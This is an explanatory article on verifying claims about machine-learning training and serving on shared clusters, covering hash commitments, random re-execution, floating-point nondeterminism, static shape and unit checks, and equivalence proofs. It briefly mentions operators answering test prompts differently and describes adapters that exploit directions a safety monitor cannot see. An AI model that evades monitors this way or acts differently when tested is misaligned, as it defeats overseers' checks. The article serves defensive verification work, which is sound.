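# Verifying constraints on machine learning training and deployment on shared infrastructure

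## What is being checked, who checks it, and on what machines

Verification in machine learning means checking claims about how someone trained a model or runs it. A developer may claim that a training run stayed under a legal limit on computation. A cloud company may promise customers that it keeps no copy of what they type. Testing the finished product cannot settle either claim. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that public products reveal nothing about non-public deployments, and that a dishonest operator might recognise test prompts and answer them differently. The evidence has to come from the computation itself, through code and configuration before a run, the machines during it, or records and proofs afterwards.

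*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early framework. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Developers would keep good enough records to show inspectors how a training run had produced those weights, and monitoring of the chip supply would stop anyone from amassing a large hidden stock. Interest has since spread to deployed models. At a May 2026 workshop held by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, proving which version of a model is running drew considerable attention. This appears feasible with current methods, and companies have commercial reasons to want it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the meeting, lists comparable evidence about training as a direction for future research.

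### Training, inference and the cluster

A language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the model's weights in many small steps. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs (the processors that do most of this arithmetic), divides each step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples, and the program measures the error in its outputs, called the loss. In the backward pass, the program computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight were moved slightly on its own. An optimiser then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a common optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each weight and uses them to set how far the weight moves.

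*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing rented training, treats a training step as a function that takes the state S(i−1) and a batch x(i) and returns the next state S(i). The state includes the weights, the optimiser's averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. Saving only the weights is not enough to repeat a step, because a rerun that lacks any other part of the state can diverge from the original run.

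Large models do not fit on one GPU. By Hugging Face's count, the weights, gradients and optimiser averages of a model with 7 billion weights take about 112 GB, while an H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory. A cluster therefore divides the work. In data parallelism, the simplest scheme, each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. A network operation called all-reduce then averages the gradients so all copies make the same update. Other schemes also split the weights or the optimiser's averages across GPUs.

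Inference runs a finished model, with no backward pass or weight update. The server runs one forward pass, picks a token from the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, divides this into two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. Generation then produces one token at a time, reading the cache instead of reprocessing the earlier text. Generating for one customer at a time is inefficient because the chip has to read all the weights from memory to produce each token, so servers batch requests from many customers. On Google's TPU v5e chip, a batch needs about 240 requests before arithmetic, rather than memory traffic, limits the speed of the model's main matrix multiplications. Servers may also keep a customer's cache after answering,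 in case the customer sends a follow-up.

### Provers, verifiers and what they must trust

The prover is the party that makes a claim about its computation, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security. A constraint is a rule that a training run, a model or a deployment must satisfy, stated precisely enough for the verifier to check. A cap on the number of operations can be measured but may not prevent the harm that led a government to write it. It may also be unclear which runs a cap covers. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, lets a scientist experiment freely and then post a blueprint for the run to be checked. It checks only whether that run followed its blueprint, so it could not enforce a cap that includes the experiments.

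Every check requires the verifier to trust something. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the totality of protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. For the claims below, it makes sense to also include people, such as the staff who hold signing keys. The size of this base differs greatly between methods. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it has loaded, requires trusting the chip's maker and how it handles keys. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about its hidden inputs, replaces most of that trust with mathematics but requires a lot of computation.

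A check is complete if it accepts true claims, and sound if it rejects false ones except with small probability. Nguyen and colleagues express these properties as error rates. Honest work passes with probability at least 1 minus the false-positive rate, and work that violates the specification passes with probability at most the false-negative rate. A stricter check catches more violations but also rejects more honest runs. In tests on small networks, their system rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs.

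How much soundness a verifier needs depends on the operator. An honest operator may still load the wrong file, or a faulty chip may corrupt a calculation without a crash or an error message (a silent error). In these cases the operator's own logs are good evidence, and the faults don't occur in response to the checks. If the operator may lie, the logs are part of the claim being checked. Such an operator will cheat wherever checking is weakest, so by Baker and colleagues' reasoning a whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Xia and colleagues assume a provider of this kind, who controls the machines from end to end and may skip updates, swap in a cheaper base model or rewrite the history afterwards. They assume that the provider can neither break the hash function nor predict the verifier's random choices, and they leave out collusion between provider and auditor.

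On rented machines, a verifier must also consider whether the tenant or the cloud operator is lying. The tenant (a customer or team that shares the machines with others) chooses the code, and the operator controls the hardware it runs on. Baker and colleagues suggest giving operators a duty to report violations. An operator can be expected to notice a violation on its own machines before an outside verifier does, so failing to report it would count against the operator.

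### Four claims by one company

Fernhill is a fictional company that sells a letter-writing assistant to medical clinics. It rents 256 of the 2,048 GPUs in a cloud operator's cluster, and other tenants use the rest. On its share Fernhill trained an existing model further on medical letters. It now serves the result there by day and uses the same GPUs for other work at night. An outside laboratory evaluated the model before launch. Fernhill makes four claims:

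1. The training claim: Fernhill trained this model on the declared data, within the declared compute limit.
2. The identity claim: the model answering requests is the one that the laboratory evaluated.
3. The privacy claim: nobody keeps customers' prompts, and no other party sees them.
4. The absence claim: no undeclared training took place on these machines.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power are accurately reported and comply with the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The training and identity claims fall under declared use. Each refers to a particular computation that somebody could in principle run again. The absence claim falls under undeclared use and is a harder kind of claim to verify, because no single record can support it and the verifier has to account for everything the 256 GPUs did. An international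 agreement might need a broader claim, since this one does not cover any other machines Fernhill may have elsewhere.

The privacy claim fits less well. Baker and colleagues treat confidentiality mainly as a condition on the verifier, who should learn whether the prover complies without learning its secrets. Fernhill's promise is about copies, which are easy to make and leave the answers unchanged. The wording must also make clear whether Fernhill is keeping a prompt if it holds a KV cache derived from that prompt for an hour while waiting for a follow-up question.

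### How machines are shared

Sharing takes four forms, and a cluster can use all of them in one day.

| Form of sharing | What happens | What it could disturb |
|---|---|---|
| In turn | One job or tenant gets the GPUs after another leaves | Data left in memory could reach the next user; unlogged hours could hide training |
| Side by side | Several jobs run at once on neighbouring GPUs, or on parts of one GPU | Measurements of power or network traffic mix several tenants' work; one tenant's activity could leak to another |
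| In one batch | One forward pass handles several customers' requests | Other customers' traffic can change the rounding, and so the answer; a software fault could mix up requests |
| Adapters on one base model | Many customers share one large model, each with a small add-on | The base model may be the evaluated one while the add-on is not |

In LoRA, the adapter method that Xia and colleagues study, training leaves a large weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where r is a small number called the rank and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original's 16.8 million. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of training the natural starting point for cryptographic proofs, because only the small adapter changes. The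 identity claim, however, also depends on the adapter. If Fernhill's model is an adapter on a base that fifty other tenants use, a correct fingerprint of the base covers over 99% of the weights but not the adapter that makes the model Fernhill's.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Such a fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, computed from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same one. Only the holder of a private key can produce that key's digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature shows who vouched for the message, but the message may still be false.

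A commitment uses a hash to fix data without revealing it. In Xia and colleagues' scheme, the provider computes c = H(B ∥ ω) for each training step, where B is the record of the step, ω is a random 256-bit string called a salt, and ∥ joins the two. The provider sends c immediately and reveals B and ω only if asked. The verifier then recomputes the hash to check that nothing has changed. Without the salt, someone could work out the record by hashing a list of likely ones and looking for a match.

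A run with thousands of steps would need thousands of such strings, and a Merkle tree reduces them to one. The prover hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root remains. Publishing the root commits the prover to every record, and opening one record out of a thousand takes only about ten further hashes. The root does not prove that the records are true, because Fernhill could commit to 10,000 invented steps as easily as to real ones. Xia and colleagues state explicitly that a valid hash does not certify that anyone ran the computation.

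### Random challenges and re-execution

The verifier can check whether the records are true by rerunning part of the work. Suppose Fernhill's training takes 10,000 steps. During the run, Fernhill commits to a record of each step and periodically saves the complete state. The steps to check are drawn at random only after Fernhill publishes the root at the end of the run. Xia and colleagues' full protocol takes its randomness from a public beacon, a service that issues unpredictable numbers at fixed times, and uses the first number issued after the root is final. For each chosen step, the verifier restores the nearest earlier saved state, runs the computation forward and compares the result with the record. If a state is saved every 50 steps, the verifier checks step 149 by restoring the state after step 100 and running 49 steps.

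The check depends on the provider committing to its records before the draw. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for checking training, requires this order so that a provider cannot alter the chosen records after seeing the draw. A provider who knew the draw in advance could do the selected steps honestly and invent the others.

Now let k of the steps be false, and let the verifier recheck each step with probability p, independently of the others. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p. All k escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the verifier catches at least one with probability

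1 − (1 − p)^k.

| False steps (k) | Detection at p = 1% | Detection at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |

In the formula above, the chance of detection depends on the number of false steps and the share of steps that the verifier rechecks, not on the length of the run. Some schemes instead draw a fixed number of items, which changes the result slightly. For 100 altered blocks among 1,000 and a 1% sample, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives a detection chance of about 65%, while the formula gives 63%.

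Random sampling is good at detecting widespread falsification but poor at detecting a small amount. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that a 10% sample catches at least one of fifty bad items with probability above 0.99, but catches a single bad item with probability 0.10. Xia and colleagues point out that after one altered training update, every later step can be computed correctly from the altered state, so the final weights differ throughout even though only one step may be false. To have a 95% chance of catching that step, a verifier would have to recheck 95% of the run. Random checks therefore support the compute part of Fernhill's training claim better than the data part, because faking a large share of the computation takes many false steps, while adding one forbidden batch takes only one.

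### Why honest reruns can differ

The formula also assumes that a rerun of honest work matches the record, but rounding can make the two differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the problem using numbers rounded to three significant digits. In that format, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at each step. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs work in binary with more digits, but each entry in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and the order of addition affects the last digits in the same way.

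The order of addition is not random. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on one GPU a thousand times and got identical results to the last bit. On a server, the order changes with the batch size, because the software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can also influence which sub-networks a token uses. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device usually repeats its results exactly, but different GPU generations may add in a different order and round differently inside their matrix units.

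Small numerical differences can grow into different answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. In one case, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word on. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model in the common 16-bit format BF16, accuracy on a mathematics test varied across the twelve set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Using 32-bit arithmetic eliminated the variation on that test.

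Nguyen and colleagues observe that two honest training runs with different random starting weights produce different, equally valid models, so comparing final weights can't show whether a run was honest. A short stretch of training that starts from a committed state and uses committed batches repeats up to rounding differences. With strict control of the software, even the rounding can match. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. A verifier whose GPUs are of a different generation from the cloud operator's may have to accept results that match only approximately. Fernhill's honest work would then pass, but so would any falsification small enough to look like rounding.

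## Constraints checked before a run

A static check examines code or configuration before anything runs. Fixing a mistake then means editing a file, while finding the same mistake halfway through training can waste weeks of machine time. A static check can also cover every input that a program might receive, which testing cannot do. But it only checks the code or configuration as written, and the machines may later do something else.

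### Types and shapes

A type is a label on a piece of data that limits the values the data can take and the operations allowed on it. For example, an age may be a whole number, which can be divided by two, while a name may be text, which can't. A type checker reads a program without running it, works out the type of each expression, and rejects the program if some operation would receive data of the wrong type. If the checker is sound, a program that passes cannot have errors of that kind on any input, but it can still have others. For example, a payroll program that adds a tax it should subtract will pass, because pay and tax are both amounts of money.

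The data in a neural network are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions, and a checker can treat their shape as part of their type. Suppose a matrix X has 8 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns, and the program multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Each entry of the result pairs a row of X with a column of W, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, so the row and the column must have the same length. In general,

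(m × k) times (k × n) gives (m × n).

Multiplying an 8 by 4,096 input by a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix W gives an 8 by 1,024 result. If a programmer stored W as 1,024 by 4,096 instead, the checker compares 4,096 with 1,024, finds a mismatch and rejects the program. It doesn't use the four million numbers in W, so the check holds for whatever values training gives them.

A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type. For example, int{v : 0 < v} is the type of whole numbers greater than zero. Image models need conditions that link several quantities. A convolution slides a small window, the kernel, across an image and computes one output number at each position. For an image of height H and a kernel of height k, the output height is

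⌊(H + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / s⌋ + 1,

where p is the padding added at each edge, d is the spacing between the kernel's sample points and s is the distance the kernel moves each time. Without padding, and with d and s equal to 1, this simplifies to H − k + 1. A 3-pixel kernel on a 7-pixel image gives an output 5 pixels high. A 15-pixel kernel on the same image gives −7, which is impossible. The refinement type requires a positive output height, and in this simple case that means a kernel no larger than its input.

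In *Refty*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote conditions like these for more than 70 operations in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common neural network frameworks. Their tool collects the conditions for every operation in a network and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true at once. If they cannot, the chosen settings are invalid, and the solver can return a smallest set of conflicting conditions. Some of these errors would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, PyTorch's convolution takes an image's colour channels before its height and width, and a model that receives them in the other order may train without crashing but give useless answers.

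To test the tool, Gao and colleagues ran each combination of settings on one batch of data and compared the outcome with the tool's prediction. On five single operations and five complete models, the tool found every faulty combination and flagged no valid one. It also checked 13,122 combinations for Inception-V3, an image model, in about 200 seconds on a 12-core machine. A one-batch trial took 6 or 7 seconds, so running one for every combination would have taken about a day. The perfect score may slightly overstate the tool's accuracy, because the same team wrote the conditions and chose the test settings. The team also mentions that a hand-written condition could be inaccurate, and the solver would not detect the error.

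Shape errors matter to everyone on a shared cluster because a job that will fail still occupies GPUs, network and storage. Gao and colleagues cite a study of 4,960 failed jobs on an internal Microsoft platform, in which mismatched tensors caused 57 (8.5%) of the 668 failures specific to deep learning. Automated searches for good settings make this worse because they launch many similar jobs together, so one error can cause tens or hundreds of them to fail.

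Shape checks, however, do little to verify Fernhill's training claim, because the declared medical letters and a forbidden set of letters produce tensors of the same shape. Many other properties do not exist until training starts. *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) therefore attaches conditions to functions of the Keras library and checks them while the program runs. One condition detects overfitting, in which the loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on data held back for testing. The conditions caught 259 of 272 faulty programs and increased running time by about 15%. They also flagged 18 of 257 correct programs, because training involves randomness. A shape checker avoids this problem because it gives the same result for the same program every time.

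### Units of measure and what a checker can decide

No procedure can decide every question about every program, so the designer of a static check has to limit what its constraints can express. A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the correct yes or no. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) presents a programming language and compiler designed around this idea, starting with units of measure.

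The compiler represents a unit as a list of whole-number exponents. With the order kilogram, metre, second, mass is (1, 0, 0), acceleration is (0, 1, −2) and force is (1, 1, −2). Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and subtracting one from another requires their exponents to match. In the expression F − ma, mass times acceleration gives (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −2) = (1, 1, −2), which matches force. If a programmer uses velocity instead of acceleration, the product is (1, 1, −1) and the compiler rejects the expression.

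Where the programmer leaves a unit out, the compiler infers it by solving equations between exponents. Haynes relies on an established result that a finite set of these equations either has no solution or has one most general solution that includes all the others as special cases. If there is no solution, the compiler rejects the program. The programmer doesn't write a proof. The method also extends to gradients, because the unit of a derivative is the unit of the output divided by the unit of the input, and dividing units only subtracts their exponents.

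Haynes adds constraints from geometric algebra, a number system used for rotations and movements. A value can mix components of several grades, such as plain numbers (grade 0), vectors (grade 1) and oriented areas (grade 2). The product of two oriented areas can contain only even grades, so the compiler can skip computing the odd ones. These constraints are also decidable, but checking them can take a lot of computation. An algebra built on d basic directions has 2ᵈ possible components, so a full list doubles with each added direction.

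The inference gains decidability by tracking only units, which describe a program very coarsely. For example, the expression F − 2ma has correct units even though the physics is wrong. The basic inference doesn't cover conditions on values, such as a range that a number must stay within, and Haynes leaves these to separate analyses and libraries of proved lemmas. Whether training converges and how large its error will be must also be established separately. Statements that relate two executions of a program still need annotations from its developers. The paper proposes a design and a way to assess its coverage and overhead, so it isn't yet clear how much of a real training program the automatic part would cover.

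### Proving that a distributed plan computes the original model

Fernhill's engineers describe their model as if it would run on one very large GPU. Software then turns that description into a plan for 256 GPUs. If the plan contains an error, the cluster trains something other than the declared model. This can happen even when everyone is honest and the logs look correct.

Take a small layer with two inputs and two outputs:

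y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂
y₂ = c·x₁ + d·x₂

In the split version, machine 1 holds the weights a and c and the input x₁, and machine 2 holds the weights b and d and the input x₂. Machine 1 computes the pair (a·x₁, c·x₁), and machine 2 computes (b·x₂, d·x₂). An all-reduce that adds instead of averaging combines them into (a·x₁ + b·x₂, c·x₁ + d·x₂), which is exactly what the original layer computes. Because a, b, c, d, x₁ and x₂ are symbols, the equality holds for every weight and every input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the general form for any number of GPUs, y = Σ W⁽ʳ⁾x⁽ʳ⁾, where GPU r holds one block of the weight matrix's columns and the matching part of the input.

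Now suppose the plan leaves out the all-reduce. Machine 1 continues with (a·x₁, c·x₁), which has two entries, the number the next layer takes. Every shape is correct, so a shape checker finds no error, and the model trains on wrong numbers without crashing. A check of the algebra can catch this mistake.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) scales this kind of proof up to a full training step, including the backward pass and the gradient updates. The tool takes two graphs of operations, one for the single-device model and one for the distributed plan. It also takes a record of how each distributed piece relates to the original, for instance as a copy, a slice or a partial sum. It cuts both graphs into matching stages. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs correspond and uses an SMT solver to check whether the outputs must then correspond. If every stage passes, the proofs for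 the stages combine into a proof for the whole step.

Even a single stage of a large model has far too many numbers for a solver, so the tool also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula with different inputs, and Lu and colleagues prove that checking a tiny version is enough, as long as it keeps the relevant structure. For example, a matrix product must keep an inner dimension of at least 2, because with an inner dimension of 1 there would be no addition to check.

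With these techniques, the tool took 8.0 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, on 8,192 GPUs. It took 9.0 hours to verify a plan for training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs, although that plan only approximated the layout DeepSeek used. Both checks ran on one 32-core server with 1.34 TB of memory. In a talk on the work, Lu and colleagues put the cost of training Llama 3 at roughly $100 million, so a check of this length costs little compared with what a faulty run could waste.

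The errors it guards against are common. Lu and colleagues counted 79 bugs specific to distributed execution in three training systems, using code changes and issue reports. Developers and users discussed one of these bugs, an incorrect scaling of the loss, for months before locating it. The tool also found new bugs in nnScaler, the training system it was built on. In one, the plan split a long text into parts but did not split the table of position codes to match, so the model treated each part as the beginning of a text.

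All of these proofs concern real numbers, and Lu and colleagues explicitly leave floating-point rounding out of scope. This is partly an advantage, because a developer who compares the outputs of two actual runs must decide whether a small difference is rounding or a bug, and the symbolic proof avoids that question. But two plans that are algebraically equal will still give different numbers when run. *AutoParallel* (2026), a tool that divides training automatically, considers only plans that match single-device execution apart from the order of additions. Its developers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model for 1,000 steps on 32 GPUs and compared the loss with that of an existing trainer. Over the last 100 steps, the two differed by 0.80% on average. Changing only the layout within the existing trainer produced a difference of 0.82%. A verifier who reruns Fernhill's training on a different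 layout should therefore expect similar gaps, and the equivalence proof cannot show whether a particular gap comes only from rounding.

The proof also takes the single-device model as its specification, so the verified plan will reproduce any mistake in that model. The proof does not cover the low-level GPU programs or communication libraries that carry out the plan. Catching errors there requires checks on the run itself, such as those in *Plumbline* (2026), which addresses validating language-model training. Some plans use deliberate shortcuts, such as limiting each token to sub-networks on a few of the cluster's machines. The tool can handle such a plan by replacing the shortcut with the exact calculation, but the proof then applies to the modified plan rather than the original.

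Shared infrastructure adds a further difficulty because each proof covers one concrete plan. If the cloud operator moves Fernhill from 256 GPUs to 192 halfway through training, the software makes a new plan, which needs its own proof. Lu and colleagues needed about 12 minutes for a proof for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which is tolerable. The eight hours needed for the largest model would be a serious obstacle if allocations changed every day.

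The program that runs may also differ from the plan that the tool checks. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a training system for Huawei's Ascend chips, reduces this risk by using one plan in two modes. The validation mode checks the data layout at every boundary between parts of the model and stops with an error at the first mismatch. The production mode then follows the same plan. The two modes can still use different low-level operations in some places, so passing validation is strong evidence, but not proof, that the layouts will also match in production.

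### Faster proofs, and proofs across different software

Much of a distributed graph has the same structure as the original, so comparing them usually doesn't require the full power of a general solver. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that instead uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Scalify puts both graphs into the e-graph and applies rewrite rules, each pairing two patterns that always give the same result. If the two final outputs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. Large models repeat nearly identical layers, so Scalify analyses one and reuses the result for the others.

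Scalify verified Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues say TrainVerify takes days on the same model, although Lu and colleagues report 8.0 hours. Scalify is probably much faster, but these figures do not show by how much because the tasks differed. Scalify's test used inference graphs for 32 processor cores, with no backward pass, while TrainVerify's proof covered a training step on 8,192 GPUs.

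Scalify is sound but not complete. It may fail to verify a correct graph when it lacks the rule that would connect the two versions. Its rules treat a sum divided among machines as equal to the undivided sum, which is exactly true for real numbers but only approximately true in floating point. Scalify can detect when the two versions use different number formats, but it does not calculate the resulting rounding error.

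Equivalence also matters for the identity claim. The outside laboratory may have evaluated Fernhill's model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, while Fernhill serves it with vLLM, a program built for speed. The two implementations use different operations and arrange the weights differently in memory. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool for comparing such pairs. Emerge runs both versions on the same input and looks for intermediate results that match within a tolerance. Each match suggests a possible rewrite rule, which the tool then tries to confirm.

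The tool can prove some rules but can only test others, depending on the operation. In GPT-2, one library cuts a tensor into pieces of width 512 and the other cuts it into three equal pieces. These agree only if the tensor is 3 × 512 wide, and an SMT solver can prove the rule under that condition. For attention, the step in which tokens draw on information from one another, vLLM uses a single fused GPU program that the solver cannot analyze, so the tool runs random inputs and accepts the rule if the outputs agree closely enough. The final verdict may therefore rest partly on testing, which could miss a rare input on which the fused program misbehaves.

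| Work | What it compares | Known bugs caught | New faults found | Numbers involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Single-device training step and distributed plan | 14 of 14 | Three kinds, in nnScaler | Real numbers |
| Zulkifli and colleagues | Single-device and distributed inference graphs | 17 of 19 | Five, in Amazon's software | Real numbers, plus a comparison of number formats |
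| Zhan and colleagues | Two implementations of one model | 10 of 13 | Eight | Symbols where a solver proves the rule, floating-point samples elsewhere |

The bug counts come from different collections, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The two bugs that Scalify missed arose outside the compilation stage it examines.

Each of these methods adds its own rules and definitions to the trusted computing base. Lu and colleagues rewrote 40 operations by hand in symbolic form, and an error in one of them could let a faulty plan pass. *Prism* (2026), a system that searches for faster versions of GPU programs, depends on similar equivalence rules, which its developers intend to be sound but do not formally prove. A verifier who did not write the tool would want to inspect its rules, or at least test them on plans with known errors.

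### Constraints built into a model's form

The checks described so far apply to the program that trains a model. Another option is to restrict the model's form so that a property holds whatever weights training produces. But proofs about a trained network's outputs generally need its final weights.

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) applies this to LoRA adapters from third parties. It considers a safety monitor that receives a model's internal state, a list of numbers x, only after multiplication by a fixed matrix M. The monitor misses any direction that M maps to zero, so an adapter that reads those directions could respond to information the monitor never receives. Checking finished adapters for this does not work well. In GPT-2, the monitor studied misses 640 of 768 dimensions, so benign adapters use the missed directions too, and no statistic that Dahlem and Vieira tried on those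 directions separated benign adapters from harmful ones.

Dahlem and Vieira make such reading impossible by restricting the matrix A in a LoRA adapter's product BA. A reads from the model's state x, and B writes the result. They require A to have the form CM for some matrix C, so the adapter's contribution, BAx = BCMx, is zero whenever Mx = 0.

A small example shows why training cannot undo this. Let the state be three numbers, of which the monitor sees the first two:

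M = [1 0 0]
  [0 1 0]

With C = [c₁ c₂], the product CM is [c₁ c₂ 0]. Training can set c₁, c₂ and B to any values, but the third entry of A stays at zero, so the third input number never affects the adapter's output. We can be sure of this without knowing the data, the number of steps or the final weights.

A recipient still has to know that the adapter has the required form. The publisher can show this with a zero-knowledge proof that A − CM = 0, which keeps A and C secret while B is public. Making the proof took between 6.4 and 48 seconds, and checking it took at most 0.35 seconds. The publisher builds the adapter from the start in exact fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, so rounding causes no mismatch between the proof and the adapter's weights. On a model with 0.5 billion weights, the restriction barely reduced the usefulness of honest publishers'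 adapters.

This guarantee is strong but narrow, and it holds only relative to the declared monitor. If that monitor checks for the wrong things, the adapter can misbehave without triggering an alert, even though its effects are visible to the monitor. The base model also keeps any blind directions it already had. Dahlem and Vieira exclude compromised servers because the proof applies to the adapter the publisher committed to and cannot show which adapter a server loaded. Fernhill could use such a proof to reassure clinics about its adapter without revealing all of it, but would need other evidence that this adapter is the one answering their requests.

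### A compute limit as a static check

A limit on training compute can also become a condition on a configuration file. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of arithmetic operations. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass does about twice as much work, because it computes gradients for both the weights and each layer's inputs. That adds 4, for a total of 6.

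Consider a declared run with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, and a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a figure of the kind that laws use as a threshold:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴.

This is below the limit, so the configuration passes. A refinement type can express the condition by requiring the pair (N, D) to satisfy 6ND < 10²⁵. With 70 billion weights (N), a checker would reject any configuration with more than about 23.8 trillion tokens (D).

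The factor of 6 is an approximation. It leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. Many training programs also save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, which raises the factor to about 8. The example would then need 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations and would still pass, but a run declared at 9 × 10²⁴ under the usual formula would not. A rule therefore has to state which operations count and, for a mixture-of-experts model, whether N includes all the weights or only those that each token uses.

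The declared compute also depends on what counts as the run. Suppose Fernhill's base model has 7 billion weights and its original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. If Fernhill trains it further on 5 billion tokens of medical letters, the formula gives 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations for the further training, or one three-thousandth as much. Including the base model's training would therefore change Fernhill's declared compute far more than any refinement of the estimate. Splitting a run causes a similar problem, because two runs of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations each would pass the check separately even though their total exceeds the limit.

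Even a perfectly worded condition tests only the numbers in the configuration file, and the actual run may differ from them. An engineer may extend the run because the loss is still falling. A job may crash and repeat several thousand steps, or a setting typed at launch may override the one in the file. A dishonest company could submit one configuration and run another. In each case, the file would still list 15 trillion tokens and pass the check.

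The same limit applies to the other claims. A reviewer might establish that Fernhill's serving code never writes a prompt to disk, but the cloud operator could copy prompts with software that the reviewer never saw. A static check is almost no use for the absence claim, since undeclared training would come from a program that nobody submitted for checking. Fernhill can at least publish a commitment to its code and configuration before it starts, but checking whether the 256 GPUs ran that code requires evidence from the machines.

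## Proofs about how a trained network behaves

Once training has fixed the weights, a proof can cover the network's behaviour as well as the program that produced it. These proofs all answer one kind of question: for every input in a stated set, does the output satisfy a stated property? If f is the network, X the set of inputs and ψ the property, the statement to prove is

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

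Like the static checks above, such a proof covers all of X, even if X is infinite. In the most widely studied case, local robustness, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and ψ requires the classifier to label all of them correctly. Tools usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ, and prove the property if they can show that none exists.

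Fernhill's four claims are about which computations took place. A proof about behaviour would support a different claim, that the model cannot produce certain outputs, and a clinic may care more about that claim.

### Bounds on a small network

The main method, bound propagation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a hidden layer of two neurons:

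h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
z = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, y), called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose we want to prove that the output z always stays below 2.5.

The simplest version tracks one interval per neuron. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and z lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose, because the intervals don't record that the two neurons share their inputs. For z to equal 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 2, but h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

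A tighter version keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. For y between −2 and 2, the straight line y/2 + 1 is never below max(0, y), so h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels x₂ and gives z ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

We can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. Each of the two neurons either outputs zero or passes its input through, so there are four cases. In these, z equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, none of which can exceed 2.

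| Method | Upper bound on z | Is z always below 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
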